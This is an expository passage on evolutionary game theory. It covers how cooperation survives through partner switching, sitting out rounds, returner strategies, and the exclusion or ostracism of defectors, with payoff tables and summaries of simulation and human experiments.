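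Unconditional cooperators survived in considerable numbers in this simulation. Roberts found that almost the whole population used one of the three helping strategies, whose shares drifted because selection hardly favored one over another. The strategy of helping anyone did as well as the more demanding ones because its players rarely had to help a defector. But these players were unconditional only about helping, and still looked first for a recipient with a good score, so they excluded defectors as the other helpers did.

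Roberts then let the habit of choosing evolve separately. About half the players ended up choosing their recipients, and the rest accepted anyone. Cooperation averaged 88 percent, with occasional invasions by defectors. Across ten simulations, cooperation was higher when players who both chose and helped were more common (a correlation of 0.71), but it was unrelated to the number of helpers who did not choose (0.02). The non-choosers seem to have benefited from cooperation that others maintained, which makes them second-order free riders. When choosing reduced a player's payoff, both cooperation and choosiness declined, but Roberts found them surprisingly robust.

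### Experiments with people

People leave bad partners when they can. Joyce and colleagues cite a 1999 prisoner's dilemma experiment by Thomas Boone and Michael Macy in which participants used the chance to change partners, and cooperation increased.

In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, Arai and colleagues (2022) asked whether people also adjust how they reward and punish when others are free to leave. They studied 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan, where people generally have fewer opportunities to form new relationships. Participants played a game in which they could return a partner's cooperation or punish a defection. The researchers told one group that they would have the same partner throughout, and the other that after two games they could switch to an unknown new partner, or stay if the current partner also wanted to.

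In both countries and both groups, people who thought that others could easily find new partners reciprocated more and punished less. This fits the models, in which generosity helps to keep a partner who could leave, and retaliation is much less effective against such a partner. But the evidence is correlational. Participants noticed whether the experiment allowed switching, but how much they reciprocated and punished varied with their beliefs about their own social world.

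## Declining to play and then returning to cooperation

Instead of leaving a defector and finding a new partner, a player can respond more mildly by sitting out a round and cooperating with the same partner again later. Sitting out is a third move, and as in the optional prisoner's dilemma, both players receive the outside option, σ, if either chooses it. In the running example (b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.9), σ lies between the payoffs for mutual defection (0) and mutual cooperation (2), and is 0.5 in the calculations below unless otherwise stated.

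A player who cooperates in the first round against an unconditional defector (ALLD) and sits out the remaining nine stops the exploitation after one round without ever defecting. The player loses 1 in the first round and then gets 0.5 a round on average, for a total of 3.5. Against ALLD, an unconditional cooperator (ALLC) totals −10 and a tit-for-tat player (TFT) totals −1. The defector gets 3 in the first round and 0.5 a round afterwards, for a total of 7.5.

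### Refusing for good

Philip Kitcher wrote about optional games in 1993, and two years later he and John Batali compared them with compulsory ones. Their Discriminating Altruist strategy never plays again with a partner that has defected against it.

A lone defector among Discriminating Altruists totals 7.5, while each Discriminating Altruist totals 20 with the others. A single Discriminating Altruist can also enter a population of defectors, which a single TFT player cannot do. Defectors earn 0 from one another, while the lone Discriminating Altruist earns 3.5. In general, it can enter if σ > c(1 − w)/w, a threshold of 0.11 here, because the outside option then makes up for the first-round loss.

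If one of two Discriminating Altruists defects by accident, however, the other never plays with it again, and both get 0.5 points a round instead of 2 for the rest of the game. The pair loses 29 points on average, compared with 20 for two TFT players, who take turns retaliating after an accident.

### Cooperators, defectors and loners in one-shot games

Sitting out can help cooperators even when players don't remember past games. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) studies a large population in which random samples of N players can join a one-shot public goods game. Each cooperator contributes 1 to a pot, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all participants, including defectors, who contribute nothing. Loners stay out and receive σ. Players fix their strategy before they know who else is in the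 sample, so these cooperators are unconditional.

Each strategy gives way to another in a cycle. Defectors do best when most players cooperate. When most players defect, loners do better, because their payoff σ is more than a group of defectors earns. When most players are loners, the few who take part end up in small groups, where contributing can raise a player's own payoff. With r = 3, a cooperator in a group of two gets back 1.5 from its own contribution of 1.

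A defector earns more than the cooperators in its own group, but cooperators can earn more on average because a larger share of them are in groups with many cooperators. Hauert and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of ten and r = 5. In a group of eight cooperators and two defectors, cooperators earn 3 and defectors 4. In a group of two cooperators and eight defectors, cooperators earn 0 and defectors 1. Across both groups, cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6.

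When r is above 2, the shares of cooperators, defectors and loners cycle around a fixed mixture under the replicator dynamics. With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, the formulas of Hauert and colleagues give long-run averages of 27 percent cooperators, 27 percent defectors and 46 percent loners. Unconditional cooperators therefore survive because their share keeps recovering, although no one retaliates against defectors or recognises them. But every strategy's average payoff over time is exactly σ, so the population does no better than it would without the game. When r is 2 or less, loners prevail most of the time and cooperation appears only in short bursts.

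The two-player donation game belongs with the second case. A pair cannot shrink to a smaller group that still plays, so a defector always earns more than a cooperator in the same population. Cooperators can still return after loners have replaced the defectors. In *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs*, Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2014) calculated how much of the time each strategy prevails when mutation is rare and selection is strong. In a well-mixed population with one kind of loner, cooperators are more common than defectors if c < σ. A single defector among cooperators earns about c more than they do, and a single loner among defectors earns σ more than they do, so when σ is larger, loners replace defectors faster than defectors replace cooperators. In the running example, σ would have to exceed 1.

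Hauert and colleagues describe their result as extremely robust. *Mobility restores the mechanism which supports cooperation in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma* (2019) disputes this for the prisoner's dilemma, reporting that the benefit of optional participation easily breaks down when players update their strategies in a fully rational way. As the title indicates, letting players move restores the benefit.

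Promises alone do not solve the problem either. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, Song and Han (2025) let two players accept or refuse a joint commitment before a one-shot optional game with b = 2 and c = 1. A commitment forms only if both accept, and it costs them a fee. Each player then cooperates, defects or exits, and can choose differently depending on whether a commitment formed, which gives 18 strategies.

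The option to exit made players somewhat more willing to commit. But when committing had any cost, cooperation fell to nearly zero and most players exited. Cooperation became widespread only when an institution gave a reward of around 0.75 to committed players who kept their word. A strict rule that rewarded only those who cooperated produced more cooperation than a flexible rule that rewarded anyone who did not defect, because the flexible rule let players commit, exit and collect the reward. The flexible rule could still give higher total payoffs when the payoff for exiting was high. As the strict reward rose, players who always committed and always cooperated became more common, but the most successful strategies cooperated only when a commitment was in place.

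### Sitting out once and coming back

Hitoshi Yamamoto, Isamu Okada, Takuya Taguchi and Masayoshi Muto (2019) added non-participation to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and let about 20,000 strategies compete in simulations. That number presumably comes from the 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to assign one of three moves to each of the nine possible outcomes of the previous round. According to Phys.org's account of the study, *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, the successful strategy sits out if its partner defected and cooperates if its partner sat out. It restores cooperation without ever deliberately defecting, even against an exploiter.

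Suppose players who follow this rule, called returners, also cooperate in the first round and whenever their partner has just cooperated. The table shows three pairs playing the simultaneous version of the running example, with each pair's payoffs in brackets.

| Round | Returner and ALLD | Two returners, the first of which slips | ALLC, which slips, and a returner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates, defects (−1, 3) | defects, cooperates (3, −1) | defects, cooperates (3, −1) |
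| 2 | sits out, defects (0.5, 0.5) | cooperates, sits out (0.5, 0.5) | cooperates, sits out (0.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | sits out, defects (0.5, 0.5) | both cooperate (2, 2) | both cooperate (2, 2) |

Against ALLD, a returner behaves exactly like a Discriminating Altruist, because the defector gives it no reason to return to cooperation. If one of two returners makes a mistake, the pair misses one round and then cooperates again. If a returner makes a mistake against ALLC, the ALLC player keeps helping and the pair misses no rounds. Unlike a win-stay, lose-shift player, a returner never keeps exploiting a partner that allows it.

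However, Univ Journal, a Japanese university news site, reports that returners came to dominate when players moved in turn, as in chess. When both players moved at once, the winner was a rule that defects after either player has exploited the other and otherwise cooperates, which looks like win-stay, lose-shift. Sigmund and Nowak (1994) had already reported in *The alternating prisoner's dilemma* that win-stay, lose-shift often wins the simultaneous game, and that the outcome can be quite different when players alternate.

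### The price of coming back

The difference probably arises because returners forgive defection too easily in the simultaneous game. When a player alternates between defecting and cooperating, a returner sits out every second round, exactly when the alternator cooperates. The alternator therefore regains the returner's cooperation without losing any points. It earns 3 and 0.5 in alternate rounds, for a total of 18.2 over the game. Against TFT, the same player gains 3 in one round and loses 1 in the next.

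When players take turns to help, this trick no longer works. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) describes an alternating game as one in which the second player learns the first player's move before choosing. A returner can then respond to a defection on its next turn. If each turn is a separate chance to help, the defector has to give up 1 to help the returner before getting any more help.

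The next table compares four kinds of resident population in the simultaneous game. Each resident earns a total of 20 when nobody makes an error, so a lone intruder can spread only if it earns more than that. The last column gives the average loss to a pair of residents when one of them defects by accident.

| Residents | A lone ALLD earns | A lone alternator earns | Cost of one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
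| ALLC | 30 | 25.3 | 2 |
| Returners | 7.5 | 18.2 | 4.7 |
| TFT | 3 | 11.1 | 20 |
| Discriminating Altruists | 7.5 | 7.5 | 29 |

Returners lose only slightly more than unconditional cooperators when recovering from accidents, and they keep both invaders out. But their margin against alternators is small, and drift towards ALLC can eliminate it. Returners and ALLC players behave identically as long as nobody defects. If errors occur, ALLC has a slight advantage, about 0.015 a round when 1 percent of moves are slips, because it does not give up a round of cooperation after a partner's slip.

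A mixture of returners and ALLC resists ALLD until ALLC passes 56 percent, a little below the 63 percent for a mixture of TFT and ALLC. Alternators can invade the returner mixture once ALLC passes 26 percent, compared with 63 percent for the TFT mixture. Against an alternator, a returner earns −2.9 and an ALLC player earns 4.2, because the ALLC player is still playing in the rounds when the alternator cooperates. An invasion by alternators therefore removes returners faster than ALLC players, which could then allow ALLD to invade.

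Against ALLD alone, returners are more resilient than TFT. Under the replicator dynamics, TFT needs at least 1/18 of the population to recover from an invasion. But returners, however few, earn more than defectors whenever ALLC players are scarce, so defectors always die out eventually. Some ALLC players survive alongside the returners, in the same sense as they do alongside TFT.

### How much the outside option should be worth

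All of this depends on σ. The table shows the totals in the running example for four values of σ, again with no errors.

| Outside option | A returner earns from ALLD | A lone ALLD earns among returners | A lone alternator earns among returners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 3 | 15.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 20.5 |
| 1.5 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 22.9 |

A better outside option protects returners, but it also raises the payoff of the defectors they exclude. Returners can enter a population of defectors one at a time only if σ is above 0.11, and they can keep alternators out only if σ is below b − c − c/w, or 0.89. This range narrows as the game gets shorter, and if w is two thirds or less, no value of σ meets both conditions.

 

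### Rules that sit out and also defect

Like Yamamoto's group, Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022) found in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* that the winners of the simultaneous game defect. They simulated 100 players who play an endlessly repeated public goods game in groups of three, with errors in 1 percent of moves. Strategies respond to how many players cooperated, defected or sat out in the previous round, which allows 59,049 deterministic strategies. The contribution was 1, the multiplier r was 1.4 and the outside option was 0.1.

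Chen and colleagues found that cooperation reached 93.9 percent when the game was repeated and players could sit out. Cooperation was low when the repeated game was compulsory, and it stayed below 40 percent in the one-shot optional game for every multiplier and outside option they tried. When they repeatedly removed and restored the option to sit out during a run, cooperation collapsed and recovered each time.

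Three kinds of strategy dominated the population more than 96 percent of the time, although they make up less than 1 percent of the available strategies. The most common answers a defection by defecting for one round, sitting out the next and then cooperating. The second most common sits out before it defects, and the third is a variant of the most common one. When Chen and colleagues removed all three, cooperation fell to 71.5 percent. Removing their closest relatives as well lowered it to 40.2 percent.

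The two-player version shows why a defection helps. Suppose everybody uses the same rule in an endless game and one player defects once. If the others defect for a round and then sit out for a round, the defector earns b, 0 and σ before cooperation resumes, instead of b − c three times. Defecting does not pay if

b/c ≥ 3/2 + σ/(2c).

Among returners, a player who defects once earns b and then σ instead of b − c twice, so deterring the defection requires b/c ≥ 2 + σ/c. Win-stay, lose-shift, which responds with one round of mutual defection, requires b/c ≥ 2. With c = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are 1.55 for the combined response, 2 for win-stay, lose-shift and 2.1 for returners. Chen and colleagues ran their two-player simulations at b = 1.65, where only the combined response deters a single defection. In the running example, b is 3, so all three responses do.

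The combination also makes up for short memories. Players who remember only the last round normally cannot sanction somebody for two rounds, because they lose track of when the sanction began. Here they can keep track, because mutual defection means one round of the sanction has passed and mutual absence means it is over. Chen and colleagues found that a second, differently labelled way of sitting out raised cooperation further when the multiplier was small.

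Letting players sit out also means that universal defection is no longer an equilibrium. In a compulsory game, nobody gains by being the only one to stop defecting, but in the optional game a player surrounded by defectors gains σ by sitting out. Chen and colleagues prove that no deterministic strategy of the type they study can sustain permanent defection in equilibrium. Permanent non-participation can still be an equilibrium, and a large outside option encourages it. Chen and colleagues found that a small outside option was enough for high cooperation, and that a very large one reduced cooperation because players preferred the safe income.

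The option to sit out does not have to be reliable. In one extension, a player who tried to sit out sometimes failed and repeated its previous move instead, but cooperation stayed high until more than 90 percent of attempts failed.

These results differ from those for players who leave for a new partner, because here the same players stay together and cooperators do not become more likely to be paired with each other. The loss of future cooperation keeps defectors out. A returner imposes that loss without defecting, but unlike an unconditional cooperator, it does not help a partner regardless of what that partner has done.

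### What people do after a defection

People seem to be more forgiving than any of the winning rules. Neuroscience News' *Game Theory Challenged* describes online experiments that Yamamoto and Akira Goto published in 2024. The experiments used four versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma: simultaneous and alternating, each with and without the option to sit out. Participants cooperated even after a partner had exploited them, although in theory they should have sat out or defected, depending on the version. They also tended to repeat their previous move, whether or not they could sit out.

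The two findings may be connected. A player who has just been exploited must have cooperated in that round, so one who repeats the last move out of habit will cooperate again without having decided to forgive. Yamamoto reads the result as evidence of tolerance, while Goto stresses that people are bound by their previous actions. Habit would explain why people keep helping a defector, but it would also make those who had begun to defect slow to stop, whereas an unconditional cooperator would never defect.

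## Excluding defectors from a group's shared benefits

A player who sits out a round to avoid a defector also gives up its own gains from playing. A group can avoid that loss by excluding the defector and continuing to play. Most models of exclusion use the public goods game from the previous section, in which each of n members can contribute c to a pot and all members share r times the total equally, whether or not they contributed.

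In the examples below, groups have five members, c is 1 and r is 3. Each contribution returns 0.6 to every member, including the contributor. Contributing therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 0.4 and raises each of the other four members' payoffs by 0.6, as in a donation game with four partners. If everyone contributes, each member earns 2, and if nobody does, each earns 0. The unconditional cooperators in this game are plain contributors, who always add to the pot and never act against those who don't.

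### Expulsion in a game of known length

When players know which round is the last, cooperation normally unravels backwards from that round. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) showed that a threat of expulsion can prevent this. The paper opens with a parable about a tribe that drives out anyone who avoids the hunt. One man stays at home, then argues that he has as much reason as anyone to hunt tomorrow and that everyone will have more meat if he remains in the tribe. The tribe expels him anyway, and the paper explains why that can be rational.

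In each round, members first vote on whom to expel, and a single vote is enough. The remaining members then either cooperate, at a cost X, or defect. An expelled member receives −Y for the round and can return in the next. If all the remaining members defect, each gets 0, however many remain.

In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's Banishment strategy, players cooperate in every round except the last and vote to expel anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. The rules also cover voting, so a member who fails to vote against a defector, or who votes against an innocent member, is expelled next.

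To see how the threat works, suppose each contribution gives 0.6 to every member present, however many there are, and Y is 1.5. A full group of five earns 2 each, while a group of four earns 1.4 each, so expelling someone costs every remaining member 0.6 a round. Working backwards from the end:

- In the last round everyone defects, because no later round remains in which to punish them. The group produces nothing, so its members lose nothing by expelling somebody before it starts.
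- In the round before, a defector gains 0.4 and then gets −1.5 instead of 0 in the last round. Defecting doesn't pay.
- In any earlier round, a defector gains 0.4 and then gets −1.5 instead of 2.
- A member who declines to vote against a defector cannot save it, because one vote is enough, and loses 3.5 by being expelled in the next round.

The threat to expel a productive member is therefore credible even when expulsion hurts the group, because members who don't vote are penalized individually, while the whole group shares the loss from becoming smaller.

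The weak point is the vote before the last round, when members are indifferent about whether to expel anyone. If voting reduced their payoffs at all, they would abstain and cooperation would break down. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen solve this by assuming "a little morality", a small satisfaction from expelling wrongdoers, which also makes cooperation the only equilibrium. They distinguish this from altruism, which could undermine cooperation if altruists were unwilling to punish.

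A plain contributor is in that position. If nobody defects, it does as well as the others until the last round, when it alone contributes and loses 0.4. But once somebody defects, the others expel it too, for not voting. Never retaliating does badly here even though every other member cooperates until the last round.

Expulsion, like shunning, can also enforce bad customs. In one of their examples, six players each earn 200 over two rounds if they all act in their own interest, but only 125 if fear of expulsion makes them follow a wasteful custom in the first round.

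### When shutting defectors out pays

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen assume that a smaller group produces less per head. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, assume instead that defectors only use up other people's shares. Their model is a one-shot public goods game in a very large population, without reputations. It has plain contributors, defectors and excluders, who contribute and also give up g for each defector in their group to bar it from the pot. One excluder is enough to bar all the defectors, who then get nothing.

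The table shows two groups of five with g = 0.03, the value Sasaki and Uchida use in their main example.

| Group | Excluder earns | Plain contributor earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 plain contributors, 2 defectors | – | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 1 excluder, 2 plain contributors, 2 defectors | 1.94 | 2.00 | 0 |

The pot holds 9 in both groups. All five members share it in the first group, while only the three who contributed share it in the second. By spending 0.06 to exclude the two defectors, the excluder raises its own payoff from 0.80 to 1.94. Costly punishment never raises the punisher's own payoff in this way, because a fine doesn't increase anyone's share of the pot.

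A single excluder can therefore invade a population of defectors. It bars the other four members, gets back three times its own contribution and keeps 1.88 after paying for the exclusions, while defectors elsewhere earn 0. In general, this works if

g < (r − 1)c/(n − 1),

which is 0.5 in the example and falls as groups get larger. It also depends on a pot that still triples when only one person pays into it. Many joint projects need several people, and a lone excluder in such a project would have nothing to keep.

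Excluders must also be able to bar enough defectors. With these numbers, a lone excluder has to bar at least three of the four. If it could bar only one, it would share its pot with the other three and lose money.

### How excluders out-earn plain contributors

Within any mixed group, a plain contributor earns more than an excluder, because both get the same share and only the excluder pays for exclusion. Yet excluders can earn more on average across the population, an example of Simpson's paradox. This can happen because every excluder's group has at least one excluder, while some plain contributors end up in groups with none. If 30 percent of the population are excluders, 50 percent plain contributors and 20 percent defectors, excluders earn 1.98 on average, plain contributors 1.84 and defectors 0.41.

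The condition follows from what one defector costs a contributor. If nobody bars it, it reduces each contributor's share by rc/n, or 0.6. An excluder avoids that loss for g, but the effort is wasted if another member would have barred the defector anyway. If z is the share of excluders, the chance that none of the remaining n − 2 members is an excluder is (1 − z)^(n − 2). Excluders therefore earn more than plain contributors when

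(1 − z)^(n − 2) × rc/n > g.

With g = 0.03, excluders do better than plain contributors until they reach 63 percent of the population. Above that share, most groups already have an excluder, so plain contributors do better by leaving exclusion to others.

Without defectors, excluders and plain contributors earn the same, so selection doesn't change their shares. But each time a few defectors appear, by mutation or migration, the balance shifts towards 63 percent excluders and 37 percent plain contributors. Defectors can spread only if excluders fall below 4.5 percent, so the mixture is well protected. Occasional defectors help to preserve it, because excluders that have become too rare have an advantage over plain contributors only when defectors are present.

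The next table applies Sasaki and Uchida's formulas to other costs of exclusion.

| Cost of barring one defector (g) | Excluders in the lasting mixture | Plain contributors | Can a single excluder invade defectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74% | 26% | yes |
| 0.03 | 63% | 37% | yes |
| 0.1 | 45% | 55% | yes |
| 0.3 | 21% | 79% | yes |
| 0.4 | 13% | 87% | yes |
| 0.6 | none | none | no |

Plain contributors survive by stable coexistence when the cost of exclusion is below about 0.52. They become more common as the cost rises, and are the large majority at moderately high costs. Without excluders, they would lose to defectors. At a cost of about 0.52, too few excluders remain to stop defectors, and cooperation collapses.

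These figures assume that exclusion always succeeds. If it succeeds only half the time, another excluder is useful even in a group that already has one. Sasaki and Uchida found that, at this success rate, plain contributors disappear when g is 0.03 and coexist with excluders when g is 0.13 or 0.18, while defectors eventually replace both when g is 0.28.

### Why fines fail where exclusion succeeds

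Sasaki and Uchida ran the same game with punishers in place of excluders. A punisher pays 0.03 to fine each defector in its group 0.5. A lone punisher among defectors loses 0.52, so punishers cannot spread unless they already make up about a quarter of the population. Once established, they keep defectors out as long as they remain above 20 percent of the population.

Punishers do not keep a large enough share of the population to repel defectors indefinitely. A plain contributor gets the full benefit of fines without spending anything to impose them, so it earns more than a punisher whenever a defector is present. The punishers' share therefore falls slightly with each failed invasion, and eventually an invasion succeeds. In a simulation of 10,000 players that began with only punishers, plain contributors gradually replaced them and defectors then took over.

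Exclusion is a much heavier sanction than punishment, although both reduce the payoff of the person imposing them by the same amount. A defector among four contributors would earn 2.4, and a single excluder takes all of it away, while a single punisher takes only 0.5. But a heavier fine would not save the punishers, because they would still earn less than plain contributors. The decisive difference is that exclusion returns something to the excluder.

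Excluders do not need to sanction plain contributors either. In preliminary simulations, Sasaki and Uchida started with players who barred plain contributors as well as defectors. Excluders who barred only defectors displaced these players, and plain contributors then coexisted with the remaining excluders.

### When excluders have to keep watch

In the model above, excluders lower their own payoffs only when there is a defector to bar. Sasaki and Uchida warned that if looking for defectors also lowered excluders' payoffs, plain contributors would always displace excluders once the defectors were gone, and full cooperation would no longer be stable.

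*Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) models groups of five that play ten rounds on average, with the same pot as before. Excluders pay 0.1 per game to monitor the others, whether or not anyone defects. In a set round, they bar every defector for the rest of the game, paying 0.4 for each one.

The population then cycles as defectors displace plain contributors, excluders displace defectors, and plain contributors displace excluders, whose payoffs are reduced by monitoring. Over a full cycle, plain contributors have the largest average share of the three, and their share is highest when exclusion happens in the first round.

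The cycle depends on whether excluders can return after defectors have taken over, and delaying exclusion makes that harder. A lone excluder among defectors supports them until it excludes them. Under Liu and colleagues' formulas, it earns 1.5 over the whole game if it excludes them in round eight but loses 0.9 if it waits until round nine. In simulations with exclusion in round nine, defectors took over completely.

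Chance and mutation affect how common each strategy is over time. In a population of 100, with mutation in one update in a hundred, early exclusion led mostly to mixtures of plain contributors and excluders. When mutation was very rare and selection strong, each of the three strategies made up the whole population a third of the time. In the very large population, frequent mutation stopped the cycles, and the three strategies settled at fixed shares.

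Plain contributors therefore coexist stably with excluders when excluders lose some payoff for each defector. When excluders instead lose a fixed amount whether or not defectors are present, plain contributors dominate for a time but remain open to the next invasion.

### Who decides on membership

A group can also refuse to admit defectors. Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated 100 players who start out as defectors. In each of ten rounds per generation, the program sorts them into groups of five candidates. Candidates see each other's image scores, which here record contributions to the pot. Refusing a candidate does not lower a player's payoff, and the multiplier r is between 1 and 2.

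Nakamaru and Yokoyama compared several ways of forming the group:

- With open membership, each candidate looked at the others' scores and decided whether to join. Cooperation never evolved, because candidates could avoid a bad group but could not remove a defector from a good one.
- With unanimous admission, a candidate had to satisfy the strictest player in the group. Cooperation evolved, especially when r was high.
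- When a candidate had to meet the average of the players' standards, cooperation also evolved.
- When one favourable vote was enough, defectors got in too easily and cooperation failed.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen concluded that the voting rule hardly matters, because all players in their model apply the same standard and so vote the same way. In Nakamaru and Yokoyama's model, players' standards differ and can evolve, which makes the rule important for unconditional cooperators. Under the one-vote rule, a contributor who would accept anybody lets defectors in, which harms the whole group. Under unanimity, its leniency has no effect as long as one other candidate is strict. If half the players are strict, about 97 percent of groups of five contain at least one strict player. Lenient contributors should therefore be able to live among strict ones without doing much harm, although Nakamaru and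 Yokoyama did not report separate results for them.

Unanimity also gives overly strict players too much power. Everybody's score starts at 0, so a candidate who demands a positive score bars the entire group in the first round. In the simulations, cooperation was interrupted by periods in which chance mutations produced many defectors, groups barred many players and payoffs dropped. Cooperation recovered once contributors formed groups again.

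Nakamaru and Yokoyama illustrate the unanimous rule with a savings club on the Japanese island of Sado. Members pay into a fund at each meeting and take turns receiving it, so a member who stops paying after their turn ruins the club. One member told an interviewer that newcomers needed everybody's consent to join.

### Plain contributors as allies

In the models so far, plain contributors benefit from excluders and give them little in return. Szolnoki and Chen (2017), in *Alliance formation with exclusion in the spatial public goods game*, found a case in which excluders need plain contributors. Players sit on a grid, and each plays in five overlapping groups, each consisting of one player and its four neighbours. The population starts with plain contributors, defectors, punishers and excluders, and players tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Excluding defectors reduces an excluder's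 payoff in proportion to the number of defectors in the group.

With r = 3.8, clusters are just strong enough for plain contributors to survive among defectors without any sanctions. Szolnoki and Chen measured how expensive exclusion could become before it failed to eliminate defectors, expressing the cost as what an excluder pays in a group with four defectors:

| Strategies that face the defectors | Highest cost at which defectors disappear |
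|---|---|
| Excluders only | 6.75 |
| Excluders and plain contributors | 9.44 |

Both costs are very high, since a contributor can earn at most 2.8 from a single group. The alliance works because excluders protect the plain contributors next to them. When a contributor has a defector on one side and an excluder on the other, the excluder bars the defector from the group they share. The contributor gets a full payoff without bearing the cost of exclusion and can displace the defector, which leaves fewer defectors next to the excluder. Under random mixing, contributors don't get this protection, so excluders cannot bear such high costs.

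At slightly higher costs, all three strategies coexist. Once defectors are gone, the remaining strategies earn the same payoff and their shares of the population drift. The model does not reintroduce defectors, which would test the result.

When the cost of fining was low, punishers replaced plain contributors in the alliance, and excluders could bear costs almost twice as high as they could alone. With r = 2, plain contributors died out early. In one example with this value, plain contributors failed against defectors when paired with either punishers or excluders, but punishers and excluders together eliminated the defectors. Plain contributors are therefore useful allies only where the pot is productive enough to keep them alive at the front.

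### Gossip and ostracism among people

*Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014) tested exclusion with 216 participants in nine sessions of 24. Participants played a public goods game in groups of four. Each person had 10 points per round, worth 2.5 cents each, and the computer doubled all contributions. Everyone played three games of six rounds, in an order that varied between sessions, and never had the same partner twice within a game.

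In the basic game, participants saw what their partners had contributed and then moved to a new group. In the gossip game, they could also send a note about one partner to that partner's next group. In the third game, the next group could read the notes and vote to exclude one person for the round, which took two votes. The excluded person earned nothing, and the other three played with a multiplier of 1.5 instead of 2.

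That change of multiplier keeps each member's return at half a point for every point contributed. The remaining members therefore gain nothing directly by excluding a free rider, unlike excluders in Sasaki and Uchida's model, and they lose if they exclude someone who would have contributed.

| | Basic game | Gossip | Gossip and ostracism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution in round one (out of 10) | 4.9 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
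| Average total over six rounds (out of 60) | 17.5 | 29.8 | 42.9 |
| Trend over the six rounds | falling | falling | rising |

The totals count an excluded player's contribution as zero, and exclusions affected 15 percent of rounds. The effects are large. Compared with the basic game, Feinberg and colleagues report an η² (the proportion of variation that a difference between games accounts for) of 0.48 for gossip and 0.66 for gossip with ostracism. Adding ostracism to gossip had an η² of 0.34. No game had ostracism without gossip, so the experiment cannot show how well exclusion works when people know nothing about newcomers.

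People used the notes as the models assume. They sent one more than 80 percent of the time when they had the chance, most often about low contributors, and groups were more likely to exclude people with bad notes. The highest contributor in a group was never excluded.

Participants also raised their contributions after being excluded, by an average of 2.9 points, compared with 0.3 points for others over the same rounds. Exclusion can therefore also work by changing how people behave, whereas in most of the evolutionary models a defector stays a defector until selection removes it. Excluding people reduced group earnings in the early rounds, but individual earnings were highest in the ostracism game by round five, and group earnings by round six.

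*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) reports a replication with simulated participants. The language-model agents also contributed most when they could both gossip and exclude others, provided their prompts made them consider their long-term earnings.

### How harmless exclusion is

Whether exclusion harms a defector depends on what it gets outside the group. In Sasaki and Uchida's model, an excluded player gets 0, the same as in a population where nobody contributes, so exclusion takes away only what others would have given it. In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, an expelled player must end up worse off than if nobody contributed. If Y were 0 in the example above, a defector in the second-to-last round would gain 0.4 and lose nothing afterwards, and cooperation would unravel. Their result for games of known length therefore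 requires expulsion to do real harm, and they count imprisonment and execution as forms of ostracism.

As a biological example of exclusion, Liu and colleagues cite bacteria that release cyanide, which poisons cheats that cannot detoxify it. By the definitions used here, this is costly punishment. A player who never retaliates could withhold a share of a common pot without breaking that rule, but could not take part in poisoning or exile.

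Groups can also make mistakes about whom to exclude. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (2016) distinguishes exclusion errors, in which a group shuts out a cooperator, from inclusion errors, in which it admits a defector. In the example based on Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, one mistaken expulsion lowers the victim's payoff by 3.5 and each of the other four members' payoffs by 0.6, so everyone has some reason to avoid it. When a pot is divided among those who remain, four contributors earn 2 each, the same as five. In that case, the remaining members lose nothing by expelling an innocent one, so their payoffs give them no reason to check the evidence.

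Mistaken exclusions do more damage the longer they last. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's outcasts can return after one round, as could Feinberg and colleagues' participants. In the model by Liu and colleagues, exclusion lasts for the rest of the game, and the excluders never make mistakes. If they did, a contributor wrongly barred in the first of ten rounds would lose about 20 points. In Nakamaru and Yokoyama's model, a player's score changes only when that player plays, so a contributor with an undeserved bad score can repair it only if some group lets it in.
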